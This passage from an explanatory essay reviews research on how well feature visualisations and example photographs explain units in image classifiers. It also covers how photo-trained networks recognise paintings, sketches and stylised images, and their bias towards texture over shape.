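This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that optimised images are especially good at isolating causes. It also suggests that some of photographs' lead in the earlier task came from correlates, because the lead disappeared when both options contained the same scene. But the task may have been too crude to separate the methods. A square of fixed size can cover several features or only part of one, and people tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effect on the channel. Accuracy varied much more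 between channels than between kinds of reference.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and researchers developed feature visualisation largely by experimenting on it. They had some reason to hope that newer networks would be easier to understand. Larger networks have more units, so fewer features have to share a unit, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

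In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this by repeating the two-photograph task with nine networks, some trained on 400 million captioned images. They covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed their quality checks. With natural references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder.

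Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network where the researchers compared the two. The researchers made no synthetic images for vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method. Synthetic images were substantially more useful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for a standard one, and only GoogLeNet's were as useful as those from the adversarially trained network. This supports the view that adversarial training makes a network's synthetic images easier to interpret. It is better evidence than how the images look, because it shows that people learned something about photographs from them.

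The most important result came from a harder version of the task. In the standard version, the two photographs lie at the ends of the unit's range. For ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it, the researchers replaced the top photograph with one from the 99th percentile and made a matching change at the bottom. A photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99% of photographs do, but in a collection the size of ImageNet's training set, about 12,800 others would excite it even more.

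With this small change, accuracy fell close to chance for people with synthetic references and dropped sharply for people with natural ones. The researchers considered whether moderate and extreme activations might reflect different kinds of behaviour, which would make the harder task unfair. They found that the distribution of each unit's activations had a single peak and tapered smoothly towards the highest values. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because a distribution with one peak can still contain responses to more than one feature. But if the features do change that close to the unit's maximum activation, an image that produces the maximum is a poor guide to the unit anyway.

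### A score that needs no participants

Each unit in these studies needs dozens of human answers, so testing an entire network this way would be very expensive. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, describes automated interpretability as based on the assumption that manual analysis is the bottleneck. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) removed this bottleneck by replacing the participants with a measure of image similarity.

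Let $E^+$ be the references that excite the unit most and $E^-$ those that excite it least. Write $\bar f(q,E)$ for the average similarity between a photograph $q$ and the images in $E$. The program computes how much more each photograph resembles the first group than the second, then compares the strongly activating photograph $q^+$ with the weakly activating one $q^-$:

$$\Delta(q)=\bar f(q,E^+)-\bar f(q,E^-),\qquad p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)\big]\Big).$$

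The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability of choosing correctly, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the researchers set using 5% of the units with human scores. A unit's final score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs. The similarities come from DreamSim, a combination of vision networks adjusted to match human judgements of which images look alike.

The scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human results when averaged over whole networks, and 0.80 for individual units, where noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to find the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. On these units, 236 new participants did much better on the easy ones and much worse on the hard ones than people had done on random units.

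The program has no information about what a unit computes, and it chooses the photograph that looks more like the references. If this is enough to reproduce human performance, participants in the original task may be doing much the same thing. They can pick the right photograph without knowing which feature the unit responds to, or how it will respond to a photograph unlike any of the references.

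Zimmermann and colleagues applied the measure to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, with photographs as references. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. An exploratory test of sparse autoencoders found no systematic difference between their features and the original units. This result doesn't support the hope that autoencoder features are easier to understand from examples, though they may have other advantages.

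The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its score was above chance even with random weights, apparently because many of the units depended on colour. The score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training photographs, then declined while the network's accuracy kept improving. The researchers suggest that the network learns simple features such as colours and basic shapes early and later replaces them with more complicated ones. Because people can sometimes predict the responses of untrained units, above-chance prediction is not evidence that a unit has learned something.

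### Fitting the image to real photographs

If photographs explain units better than optimised images do, one might try making the optimised images more like photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) does this by adjusting an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs, usually 50, instead of maximising the activation.

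The matching method comes from style transfer and works much like the histogram loss, except that the program first averages the references' sorted activations by rank, so that the new image has a single set of targets. Suppose a channel has four positions, and two references produce the sorted activations $(0,0,2,6)$ and $(0,2,4,6)$. Their average is $(0,1,3,6)$. If the new image gives $(5,1,0,2)$, its largest value should be 6 and its second largest 3, so the target is $(6,1,0,3)$. The loss is the average squared difference, $(1+0+0+1)/4=0.5$. An image covered in repeated eyes, a common result of activation maximisation, would have too many high activations in the eye channels and therefore a high loss.

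The references for a class are random photographs from that class. The references for a unit inside the network are the small crops that excite it most, each from a different photograph. For these inner units, VITAL also weights the activations by relevance, an estimate of how much each activation contributes to the target unit's response. If the target responds to beaks, this reduces the influence of channels that respond to the grass behind the bird.

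The results are much easier to recognise. The table shows how often ResNet50 and a separate CLIP network gave the intended label to images of ResNet50's classes. DeepInversion, an older method, also uses feature statistics but raises the class score directly.

| Images | Correct label from ResNet50 | Correct label from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that ResNet50 labels correctly | 100% by selection | 69.1% |
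| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |

Görgün and colleagues also ran a study with 58 participants. People rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images of inner units matched crops that excited those units, and described class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The free descriptions are the most convincing evidence, because nobody had told the participants what the images were supposed to show. The crop ratings are weaker evidence, because they measure resemblance to the kind of crop that VITAL uses as its target.

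The gap in the table may be partly due to the settings used for the older methods. In Fel and colleagues' tests, VGG16 recognised most MACO images made for another network, but here ResNet50 recognised fewer than a third of those made for its own classes. Even so, the improvement in recognisability is too large and consistent to dismiss.

It is much less clear whether the images are more faithful to the network. When VITAL visualises a class, its loss contains no term for the class score. The class affects the image only through the choice of photographs, so the image shows what those photographs have in common in the network's representation, including features that may not affect the label.

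For example, when the researchers applied relevance weights to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image mainly showed the cap and its colouring. Without the weights, it showed more of the mushroom, including the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between helping people understand the image and staying faithful to the network's reasoning, and they used the unweighted version for their main class results.

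Another of their experiments mixed photographs of other classes into the references. With 20 such photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The network under study stayed the same, so the references alone changed the pictures. ResNet50 still labelled 99.9% of the pictures correctly, so its own label is a poor check on whether the references were appropriate.

The CLIP score measures how typical an image looks. For one vision transformer, ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's images but only 64.8% of real photographs that the transformer had labelled correctly. A synthetic image can look more typical of a class than a photograph does, though it can hardly be a more faithful example. Görgün and colleagues remark that some of their images look like Manet paintings but that people can still understand them.

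The evidence of faithfulness is better for inner units. The researchers compared each synthetic image with the 50 photographs that most excited the same unit. A VITAL image produced the higher activation about 56% of the time, against 26% for MACO and 31% for the Fourier method. VITAL's images therefore contain something that excites the unit about as strongly as the best photographs do. The low scores for the other two methods are surprising because both are designed to maximise activation. Their images were usually not superstimuli, perhaps because random transformations and other constraints held the activation down.

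A second study, with 42 people, used the task with partly covered photographs. For nine inner units, people were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. The study was small, so the gap between VITAL and MACO is probably about eight answers out of 126. All three scores are far above the 67% that people scored with synthetic images in the 2021 study, so the trials were probably easier. The second study had no group without visualisations, which would have shown how much easier they were.

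Zhou and colleagues still group VITAL with MACO as a method whose regularisation can introduce artefacts. That may be a little unfair to the images of inner units, which passed a test of activation. For classes, however, the evidence mainly shows that VITAL makes good pictures of what the reference photographs contain.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

It is possible to predict a unit's response without knowing how the network produces it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied this process by comparing the activations that visualisations and photographs cause in the layers before the output. They used GoogLeNet's class units because the labels establish what each unit should respond to.

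For every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations caused by pairs of images. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average for two photographs of one class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average for photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ the average for a class visualisation and a photograph of that class. They rescaled the last of these so that the result is

$$\frac{r_{\text{vis}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

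A value of 1 means that the visualisation activates the layer as a photograph of the class would, and 0 means that it has no more in common with such photographs than an unrelated photograph has. The values were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, a cat visualisation was no closer to photographs of cats than photographs of pizza were.

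Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. As they acknowledge, an image can activate early layers differently from photographs just because it has unusual colours or fine detail. A visualisation that isolates the cause of a response should also leave out things that photographs of a class tend to share, such as the sky behind aeroplanes, and this would lower its similarity to those photographs. But these explanations are less persuasive for the middle layers, where a good picture of a cat ought to activate some of the same part detectors as a photograph of a cat. The result is a serious problem for anyone who uses a class visualisation to trace how GoogLeNet recognises a photograph.

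The researchers offer the comparison as a sanity check for new methods, which can expose a problem but can't certify that a method is sound. VITAL matches activations at several depths, so it would probably do well on this check almost by construction. A high value would then show that the fitting had worked, but not that the picture contains what the class unit uses.

The researchers also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while leaving its behaviour on ordinary photographs almost unchanged.

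### What a maximum leaves open

Better optimisation can't solve all of these problems, because even a function's exact maximum is little help in predicting its other values. Geirhos and colleagues make this precise by generously assuming that the viewer knows exactly which images give a unit its lowest and highest activations, and knows both values. The viewer may use any rule to predict the activation for a new image.

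Consider two units that each take one input between 0 and 1:

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=x^{20}.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ have a minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x=1$, so their visualisations are identical. But at $x=0.9$, $f$ gives 0.9 and $g$ gives about 0.12, so any single prediction must be wrong by at least 0.39 for one of them. A higher power makes the disagreement worse. At $x=0.97$, $f$ gives 0.97 and $x^{200}$ is about 0.002, so any single prediction must be wrong by at least 0.48 for one of them.

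The theorem generalises this. For any prediction rule and any unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ of the same general kind with the same extremes, for which the rule's prediction $\hat f$ fails badly somewhere:

$$\max_x\big|f'(x)-\hat f(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

A viewer who always guesses halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than this amount. So in the worst case, knowing which images produce the extremes adds nothing to knowing the range. A companion result shows that the viewer can't be sure which extreme a new activation is closer to. In the example, 0.9 is closer to the maximum and 0.12 to the minimum.

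These results hold for neural networks in general, including networks that fit their training data as well as possible. They also hold when we know that a unit is convex, or that its activation never falls as the input rises, since $x$ and $x^{20}$ are different functions with both properties.

Even for a linear unit, the maximum and minimum may not determine the other responses. If each input ranges from 0 to 1, as pixel values do, the earlier unit $3x_1+4x_2$ and the unit $6x_1+x_2$ both have a minimum of 0 at $(0,0)$ and a maximum of 7 at $(1,1)$. But for the input $(0,1)$, the first gives 4 and the second gives 1. The earlier example limited the length of the input to 1, so the best input and its activation together determined the weights. How much a maximum reveals about a unit therefore depends on which inputs are allowed and what one already knows about the unit.

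A limit on how steeply the activation can change also helps. If a one-input unit has a slope of at most 2 and reaches 1 at $x=1$, its activation at $x=0.9$ must be at least 0.8. This rules out $x^{20}$, which has a slope of 20 at $x=1$. Geirhos and colleagues find that knowing such a limit can be enough to determine which extreme an activation is closer to, but only if the limit is small. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to small changes, which may partly explain why the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had more informative images. But two photographs usually differ in many pixels, so the limit would have to be very strict for us to infer much about a unit's activation on one from its activation on the other.

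### How people can still beat chance

Visualisations can be useful even though the theorem rules out guarantees. A misleading unit with the same extremes always exists, but the theorem doesn't establish how often training produces one. The units of a trained network are a very small selection from all possible functions. People also know a lot about photographs, so someone who sees fur in a visualisation can reasonably expect the unit to respond to other pictures of fur. This guess can be right most of the time without being guaranteed. Geirhos and colleagues accept that visualisations are useful for analysing a network's hidden representations.

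The participants' success is therefore compatible with the theorem. They also had an easier task than the viewer in the theorem, because they only had to choose between two photographs from opposite ends of a unit's range. The units $x$ and $x^{20}$ put every pair of inputs in the same order, so anyone who knew that the activation rises with $x$ would always choose correctly, even without knowing whether the activation at 0.9 was 0.9 or 0.12.

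The layer-by-layer comparison is also compatible with the participants' success. A person can see something like a dog's face in both a visualisation and a photograph, and correctly predict that both will excite the unit, even if the network produces the two responses through different activations. The visualisation then helps the person predict the unit's response but is misleading about how the network produces it.

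In ResNet-50, an ordinary trained network, people learned almost nothing from synthetic images about photographs at the 99th percentile of its units' activations, so the problem is not limited to unrepresentative worst cases. The theorem doesn't establish whether this will happen in a particular network, which makes the experiments a better guide to how useful the images are. The experiments suggest that the images give a rough idea of what activates a unit most strongly, but very little idea of how it responds to other photographs.

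Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation for exploration rather than confirmation, and always combining it with other methods, such as looking at photographs that strongly activate the unit. This is sensible, but adding photographs does not fully solve the problem. In the 2021 experiment with covered photographs, synthetic and natural reference images together helped no more than either kind alone. Selecting the photographs is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues point out that when high activations are rare, most photographs above a threshold are only just above it, so a slightly different threshold can change which photographs are selected and what the feature appears to mean.

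Visualisations and photographs are useful together mainly because one can contradict the other, as photographs did for the GoogLeNet channel whose visualisation looked like a dog's head. Confirming that this channel responds mostly to fur would require measuring its activation on many ordinary photographs with and without fur, including many that activate it only moderately.

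## Recognition of paintings, drawings and abstract prints by networks trained on photographs

The tests so far used photographs. Researchers have also tested photo-trained networks on paintings and drawings. They call the task cross-depiction recognition, which means recognising an object, such as a horse, whether it appears in a photograph, an oil painting or a child's drawing.

Evans calls recognising the objects in artworks the simplest test of whether a network can understand art, but found little research on it in 2019. The article cites one test on European paintings that used YOLO, a photo-trained detector that draws labelled boxes around objects. Evans judged the results "fairly impressive but substantially below human performance". When Evans tried a later version of YOLO on another painting, it labelled people as "stop sign" and "frisbee". There was more research than this suggests,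 and it shows more clearly what carries over from photographs to art.

### Fifty kinds of object

In *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (2015), Cai, Corradi and colleagues collected between 90 and 138 pictures of each of 50 kinds of object, about half of them photographs and half artworks. A network trained on ImageNet photographs turned each picture into a list of activations. They trained a linear classifier on the activations from 30 pictures of each kind and tested it on the rest, where guessing would be right 2% of the time. For comparison, they also tried hand-designed local features and a model of how an object's parts are arranged.

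| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Network activations | Hand-designed features | Arrangement of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 97% | 84% | 85% |
| Both | Photographs | 96% | 80% | 90% |
| Artworks | Photographs | 91% | 64% | 83% |
| Artworks | Artworks | 89% | 74% | 89% |
| Both | Artworks | 87% | 69% | 89% |
| Photographs | Artworks | 73% | 44% | 83% |

With network activations, accuracy fell from 97% to 73% when a linear classifier trained on photographs had to label artworks. Accuracy on artworks rose to 89% when the classifier was trained on 30 artworks of each object. The network was trained on photographs in every case, and only the linear classifier changed. The activations therefore already contained most of the information needed to label the artworks, and much of the drop came from how the classifier had learned to use them.

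For example, suppose one feature responds to a curved outline and another to yellow. In photographs, bananas give $(1,1)$ and other objects give $(0,0)$, so a classifier might add the two numbers and label the image "banana" if the total is above 1. A pencil drawing of a banana gives $(0.9, 0)$, which totals only 0.9, so the classifier misses it. A classifier trained on drawings would ignore the second feature and might require only that the first exceed 0.45, so it would recognise the drawing. The outline feature still works on drawings, and the failure comes from the labelling rule learned from photographs.

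The model of parts, which had no neural network, described an object as eight parts and learned how far apart they usually are. Its accuracy barely fell from photographs to artworks, and Cai and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of parts changes less between media than surface appearance does. This is plausible, but their results are mixed, because the model's score fell from 89% on photographs to 71% on artworks when it also had to locate the object.

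### Distances between pictures

To explain the drop, Cai and colleagues measured how far apart the pictures were. They averaged the photographs of each object, and separately the artworks, and compared distances $d$ between the averages. Write $x_P$ and $x_A$ for the photographs and artworks of one object, and $y_P$ for the photographs of another. In 67% of all such comparisons, the change of medium made more difference than the change of object, as in

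$$d(x_P, x_A) > d(x_P, y_P).$$

The averages tended to form two groups, one of photographs and one of artworks. The researchers measured the distances between raw pixel values, after reducing them to four dimensions, so this is not a finding about what networks learn. Boulton and Hall (2019) repeat the result in *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations*, where they argue that the networks' representations are at fault. Pixel distances are weak support for that argument. Moving a horse from the left of a photograph to the right changes most of the pixels, but a deep layer may respond to both versions in much the same way.

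The classification results are more informative about the network. If photographs and artworks of an object gave similar activations, a rule learned from photographs would have worked better on artworks, so the activations must differ to some extent. But the difference can't be very large, because a single linear classifier trained on both kinds of picture correctly labelled 96% of photographs and 87% of artworks.

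Cai and colleagues also conclude that artworks vary about a thousand times as much as photographs, but they report a much higher variance for photographs (2.65 million) than for artworks (3,420).

### Finding people in paintings

The 50-object collection proved fairly easy, so the same group built a harder one called People-Art. It has pictures from 41 art movements, along with cartoons and photographs, and the task is to draw a box around every person. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by enough:

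$$\frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that either box covers}} \ge 0.5.$$

This is fairly strict, because a box of exactly the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width.

The usual score is average precision. The program ranks its boxes from most to least confident and, each time it reaches a correct one, computes the share of boxes so far that are correct. The score is roughly the average of these shares, counting zero for every person the program misses. If a picture contains two people and the ranked boxes are correct, wrong and correct, the shares are $1/1$ and $2/3$, and the average precision is about 83%.

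| Detector | Year | Adjusted on | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-CNN | 2015 | Photographs | 26% |
| R-CNN | 2015 | People-Art | 40% |
| YOLO | 2015 | Photographs | 45% |
| Fast R-CNN with VGG | 2016 | Photographs | 43% |
| Fast R-CNN with VGG | 2016 | People-Art | 59% |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-152 | 2021 | Stylised photographs | 68% |

All these networks were first trained on ImageNet. The 2016 results come from *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs* (Westlake, Cai and Hall, 2016), which concludes that networks trained only on photographs fit photographs too closely. Training the same network further on art raised its score by 16 percentage points, which supports this conclusion. The score of 59% also reflects false detections, so it doesn't mean that the network overlooked four people in ten. At one typical setting, more than half of the false detections were boxes in roughly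 the right place that covered two people or cut off someone's legs. Some of the others were animals, which also have faces and bodies.

Performance also depended on the network's design. On a set of Picasso paintings, YOLO scored 53% after training on photographs alone, while Fast R-CNN reached at most 45% even after fine-tuning on People-Art.

Westlake and colleagues also tested which layers carry over to art by keeping the early layers fixed and retraining the rest on art. The first three or four layers worked unchanged, but fixing five or more made the results much worse. This fits the success of style transfer, but it is only weak evidence that the early layers work because of what they learned from photographs, since the study didn't compare them with untrained layers.

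In another experiment, they removed the information about where features lay within each candidate box. Average precision fell from 59% to 40%, lower than for the network that kept this information but had adapted only to photographs. Layout was therefore important for finding people in art, whereas VGG could label ImageNet photographs almost as well from Gram matrices, which discard layout. But the tasks are different, and some of the drop may have occurred because it is hard to place a box accurately without knowing where anything is.

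In *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer*, Kadish, Risi and Løvlie (2021) trained a network to detect people in art using 58,672 photographs, each given the style of a painting. Style transfer leaves people roughly where they were, so the existing bounding boxes around them remained valid and nobody had to label any art. The detector scored 68% on People-Art without training on any of its pictures. Some of its improvement over older detectors may have come from its newer network and larger training set. It still missed stick figures and very abstract people, probably because style transfer changes colour and texture but hardly alters shape.

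This network had some exposure to art, because it was trained on tens of thousands of images with the colours and brushwork of real paintings. However, the people in those images had the proportions of people in photographs.

### ImageNet categories in other media

Two larger tests use ImageNet's own categories, so researchers can run them on a standard ImageNet classifier without further training. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. For each of the 1,000 categories, they searched the web for black and white images with the query "sketch of" and the category's name, removed the wrong ones by hand and kept 50. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies.

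AlexNet, the design that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, labelled 12% of the sketches correctly. The right label was among its five best guesses for 25% of them, compared with about 84% of photographs for the winning entry. Random guessing would score 0.1% and 0.5%, so some of what the network had learned applied to sketches, but not much. Its mistakes often made some sense when looking only at part of the sketch, such as "hook" for a stethoscope, "safety pin" for a tricycle and "swab", meaning a mop, for an Afghan hound.

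*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) describes ImageNet-R, a dataset that covers many more media. It contains 30,000 images of paintings, cartoons, sculptures, tattoos, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. Online workers and then graduate students checked that each image showed the right object. The table gives the share of images that each network labelled correctly.

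| Network | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-50, with about ten times as many training photographs | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 74.9% | 31.4% |
| ResNet-50, with stylised training photographs | 91.1% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-50, with two other kinds of distortion in training | 92.0% | 46.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% |

Training on ten times as many photographs hardly improved recognition of artworks, while altering the look of the training photographs improved it more. Many researchers suspect that reliance on texture explains part of the drop in accuracy from photographs to artworks.

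The result for adversarial training is surprising, given how recognisable the pictures made with such networks are. The adversarially trained network was slightly worse than an ordinary one at labelling pictures made by people. It was also much worse on photographs, so its accuracy dropped less between photographs and these pictures. A classifier that produces good images is not necessarily good at understanding art.

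Networks do worse than people in these tests partly because the people who built the collections kept only pictures they recognised. Still, ResNet-50 mislabelled nearly two thirds of pictures that were clear to human checkers.

A network trained on some kinds of art can still struggle to recognise others. Boulton and Hall used *PACS*, a smaller benchmark of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories, to train AlexNet on three of the four media and test it on the fourth. It correctly classified 88% of photographs, 66% of cartoons, 61% of paintings and 56% of sketches. Photographs may have been easiest because the network had already been trained on ImageNet. The best specialised method they compared for generalising to unseen media raised the average from 68% to 73%. Fixing the last layer at random weights alone raised it to 70%.

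### Why models trained on web images don't settle the question

These older scores are a poor guide to current models. In *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing*, Meyer, Kun and colleagues (2024) tested GLIP, a detector trained on images paired with text, on People-Art. GLIP scored 56% on a stricter measure that averages over several overlap requirements, compared with 36% for the detector that Kadish and colleagues had trained on stylised photographs.

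Meyer and colleagues also ran two detectors on Picasso's series *The Bull*, which begins with a lifelike animal and ends with a few lines. A photo-trained detector found a "cow" in three of the prints in 2021, and GLIP labelled all of them "bull" in 2023.

This is progress in recognising art, but it doesn't show that features learned from photographs are enough, because web images include a lot of art, probably including *The Bull* with its title. The same problem arose earlier on a smaller scale, when Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on a billion Instagram images could improve accuracy on ImageNet-R. They discounted the result because Instagram contains renditions.

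In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated how many renditions, such as paintings and drawings, appear in a collection of 200 million captioned web images. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then used most of these to train classifiers to sort the collection. At least 7.9% of the collection, or about 16 million images, were renditions. A less cautious estimate was 13.9%.

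For ImageNet's training set, the corresponding figures were 0.4% and 1.2%, or roughly 5,000 and 15,000 images. ImageNet's organisers had asked for photographs only, so these images are mostly mistakes or borderline cases. Evans conceded that ImageNet is not entirely free of art, but at these rates, treating it as free of art still seems a reasonable approximation.

Removing copies of the test pictures from web data is not enough to make it suitable for testing how networks trained on photographs recognise renditions. An earlier study removed such copies and found that CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, still recognised renditions well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions. A model tested on a new sketch of a violin may therefore have been trained on thousands of other sketches, including some of violins.

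They therefore trained CLIP on 57 million images that their classifier had marked as natural. This model did noticeably worse on renditions than CLIP trained on ordinary web data, and they conclude that much of the original model's success came from training on renditions. At the classifier's intended precision of 98%, about a million of the 57 million images might not be natural, and a very detailed painting could count as natural because the labelling rules depended on fine texture. Any art that got through would have helped the restricted model recognise renditions, so it can't explain the drop. The restricted model could still recognise some renditions. Like the older tests, this suggests that features learned from photographs carry over in part.

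### Perception Engines

*Shared Visual Abstractions* (White, 2019) describes Perception Engines, the artist Tom White's system for making drawings with classifiers trained on photographs. A program draws using a small number of controls, such as stroke position, stroke thickness and ink colour. Six ImageNet classifiers score each drawing for a chosen category, and a random search looks for settings that raise the score. White then prints the drawing in ink, photographs the print and gives the photograph to the classifiers.

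The controls act as a regulariser, because a few strokes of ink can't reproduce a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. Printing and photographing the drawing adds a further check by slightly altering colour, lighting and position. The controls also mean that much of what looks like art in the prints comes from White's drawing system. White designed the strokes that the program could use, although the exhibition The Future of Indeterminacy describes the process as transforming the training images "with no human intervention".

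White tested the prints on seven further ImageNet classifiers that had not been used to make them. For a print of a tick, nearly all of the 13 networks gave "tick" a very high score. One of the seven, InceptionResNetV2, responded more strongly to the print than to any of the 50 photographs of ticks in ImageNet's validation set, so in this respect the print is a superstimulus for that network.

In *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art*, Hertzmann (2019) suggests that ImageNet classifiers recognise drawings because they learn to tell photographs of violins from photographs of other things, but never have to tell photographs from drawings. A drawing can therefore score very highly by including the features that distinguish a category, and being unrealistic doesn't lower its score.

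### Found pictures and optimised pictures

Evans treats White's prints as further evidence that networks generalise from photographs to stylised pictures. They are evidence of a more limited kind than ImageNet-Sketch provides. A test on found pictures $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_i$ measures how often the network's label $\hat y$ is right, whereas White's search looks for the drawing with the highest score:

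$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(x_i)=y_i\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_z\, s\big(D(z)\big).$$

Here $D(z)$ is the drawing the program makes with settings $z$, and $s$ is the drawing's score. The maximum score can be high even if the average is very low. A network that recognised only one drawing of a tick in ten thousand could still guide a search to that drawing. So the prints show that some drawings contain what a photo-trained network uses to recognise a tick, but not that the network would recognise a tick drawn by someone else.

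Because the print succeeded on seven other classifiers, it can't merely be exploiting a peculiarity of the original six. *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that networks with different designs tend to agree about White's images. But all 13 classifiers learned from the same photographs, so they may share peculiarities. Adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for, which gave White the idea of using several networks. Agreement between networks shows that they learned something in common, though a person might not recognise it.

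To guide another drawing, White trained classifiers on photographs of eyes and faces. Google's commercial image service gave the drawing labels including "Face", "Eye" and "Eyelash". A peculiarity of ImageNet is therefore unlikely to explain these labels, but Google's training data are unknown and may well include art.

As with style transfer, recognition by people is better evidence. White showed 12 students four pairs of prints and asked them to match each pair with one of four words: chicken, tripod, cabbage or starfish. All 12 got every answer right. A student guessing each answer separately would get all four right once in 256 attempts on average, so the prints clearly contain something people can use to match them to the words.

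The choice was easy, though, since a rough count of legs or arms could be enough to tell these four things apart. Hertzmann calls the images "barely-recognizable", and *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* notes that people sometimes see the resemblance only after learning the label. A harder test would have people name the prints without a list of options, as Görgün and colleagues did with their class images.

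## Stylised images as a test of reliance on shape or texture

Networks trained on photographs recognise drawings poorly, and one suspected reason is that drawings lack the surface texture of real objects. But drawings differ from photographs in many other ways, so low accuracy doesn't show that texture is responsible. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* when they tested convolutional networks (CNNs) on silhouettes and outlines. The networks did much worse than people, but they had also never seen such images in training.

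Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to make cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The label "cat" matches the shape in this image, while "elephant" matches the texture.

### A cat with elephant skin

The stylised images were made from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were usually close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so the "bottle" textures were pictures of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that four ImageNet networks all labelled correctly.

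They then used the style transfer method of Gatys and colleagues, with an object photograph as content and a texture picture as style. They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture categories, or 1,280 in total. The shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of these, which left 1,200 images in which they conflicted.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 categories onto the same 16. The score is

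$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of images that received the shape label and $n_t$ the number that received the texture label. Images that received any other label don't count. A network with a score below 50% has a texture bias.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A network trained on a different collection of photographs had a texture bias similar to that of its ImageNet counterpart.

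In a control experiment, ten other people tried to ignore the shape and choose the texture, but they still had a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues infer that people find shape extremely hard to ignore. Alternatively, the participants may not have recognised many of the textures.

### Training on stylised photographs

The researchers also made Stylized-ImageNet by giving each ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. Texture no longer predicts the label in these images, but the overall shape mostly survives. Training on them raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the texture bias must have come largely from the training images.

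Small details seem unusually useful for labelling ImageNet photographs. A modified ResNet-50 whose units each respond to at most 9 by 9 pixels included the right label in its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. When trained and tested on stylised images instead, it did so for 10%, compared with 79% for a normal ResNet-50. These results don't show that a normal ResNet-50 relies on such small patches to label ImageNet photographs.

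Geirhos and colleagues also argue that shape bias makes networks more robust, but their evidence is mixed. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, a network trained on ordinary photographs had an error score of 76.7. Adding stylised photographs to the training set lowered the score to 69.3, but training on stylised photographs alone raised it slightly, to 77.3. If shape bias were the main cause of robustness, the network trained only on stylised photographs should have done well. The greater variety of images in the combined training set may explain the improvement better.

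### Crops, colour and blur

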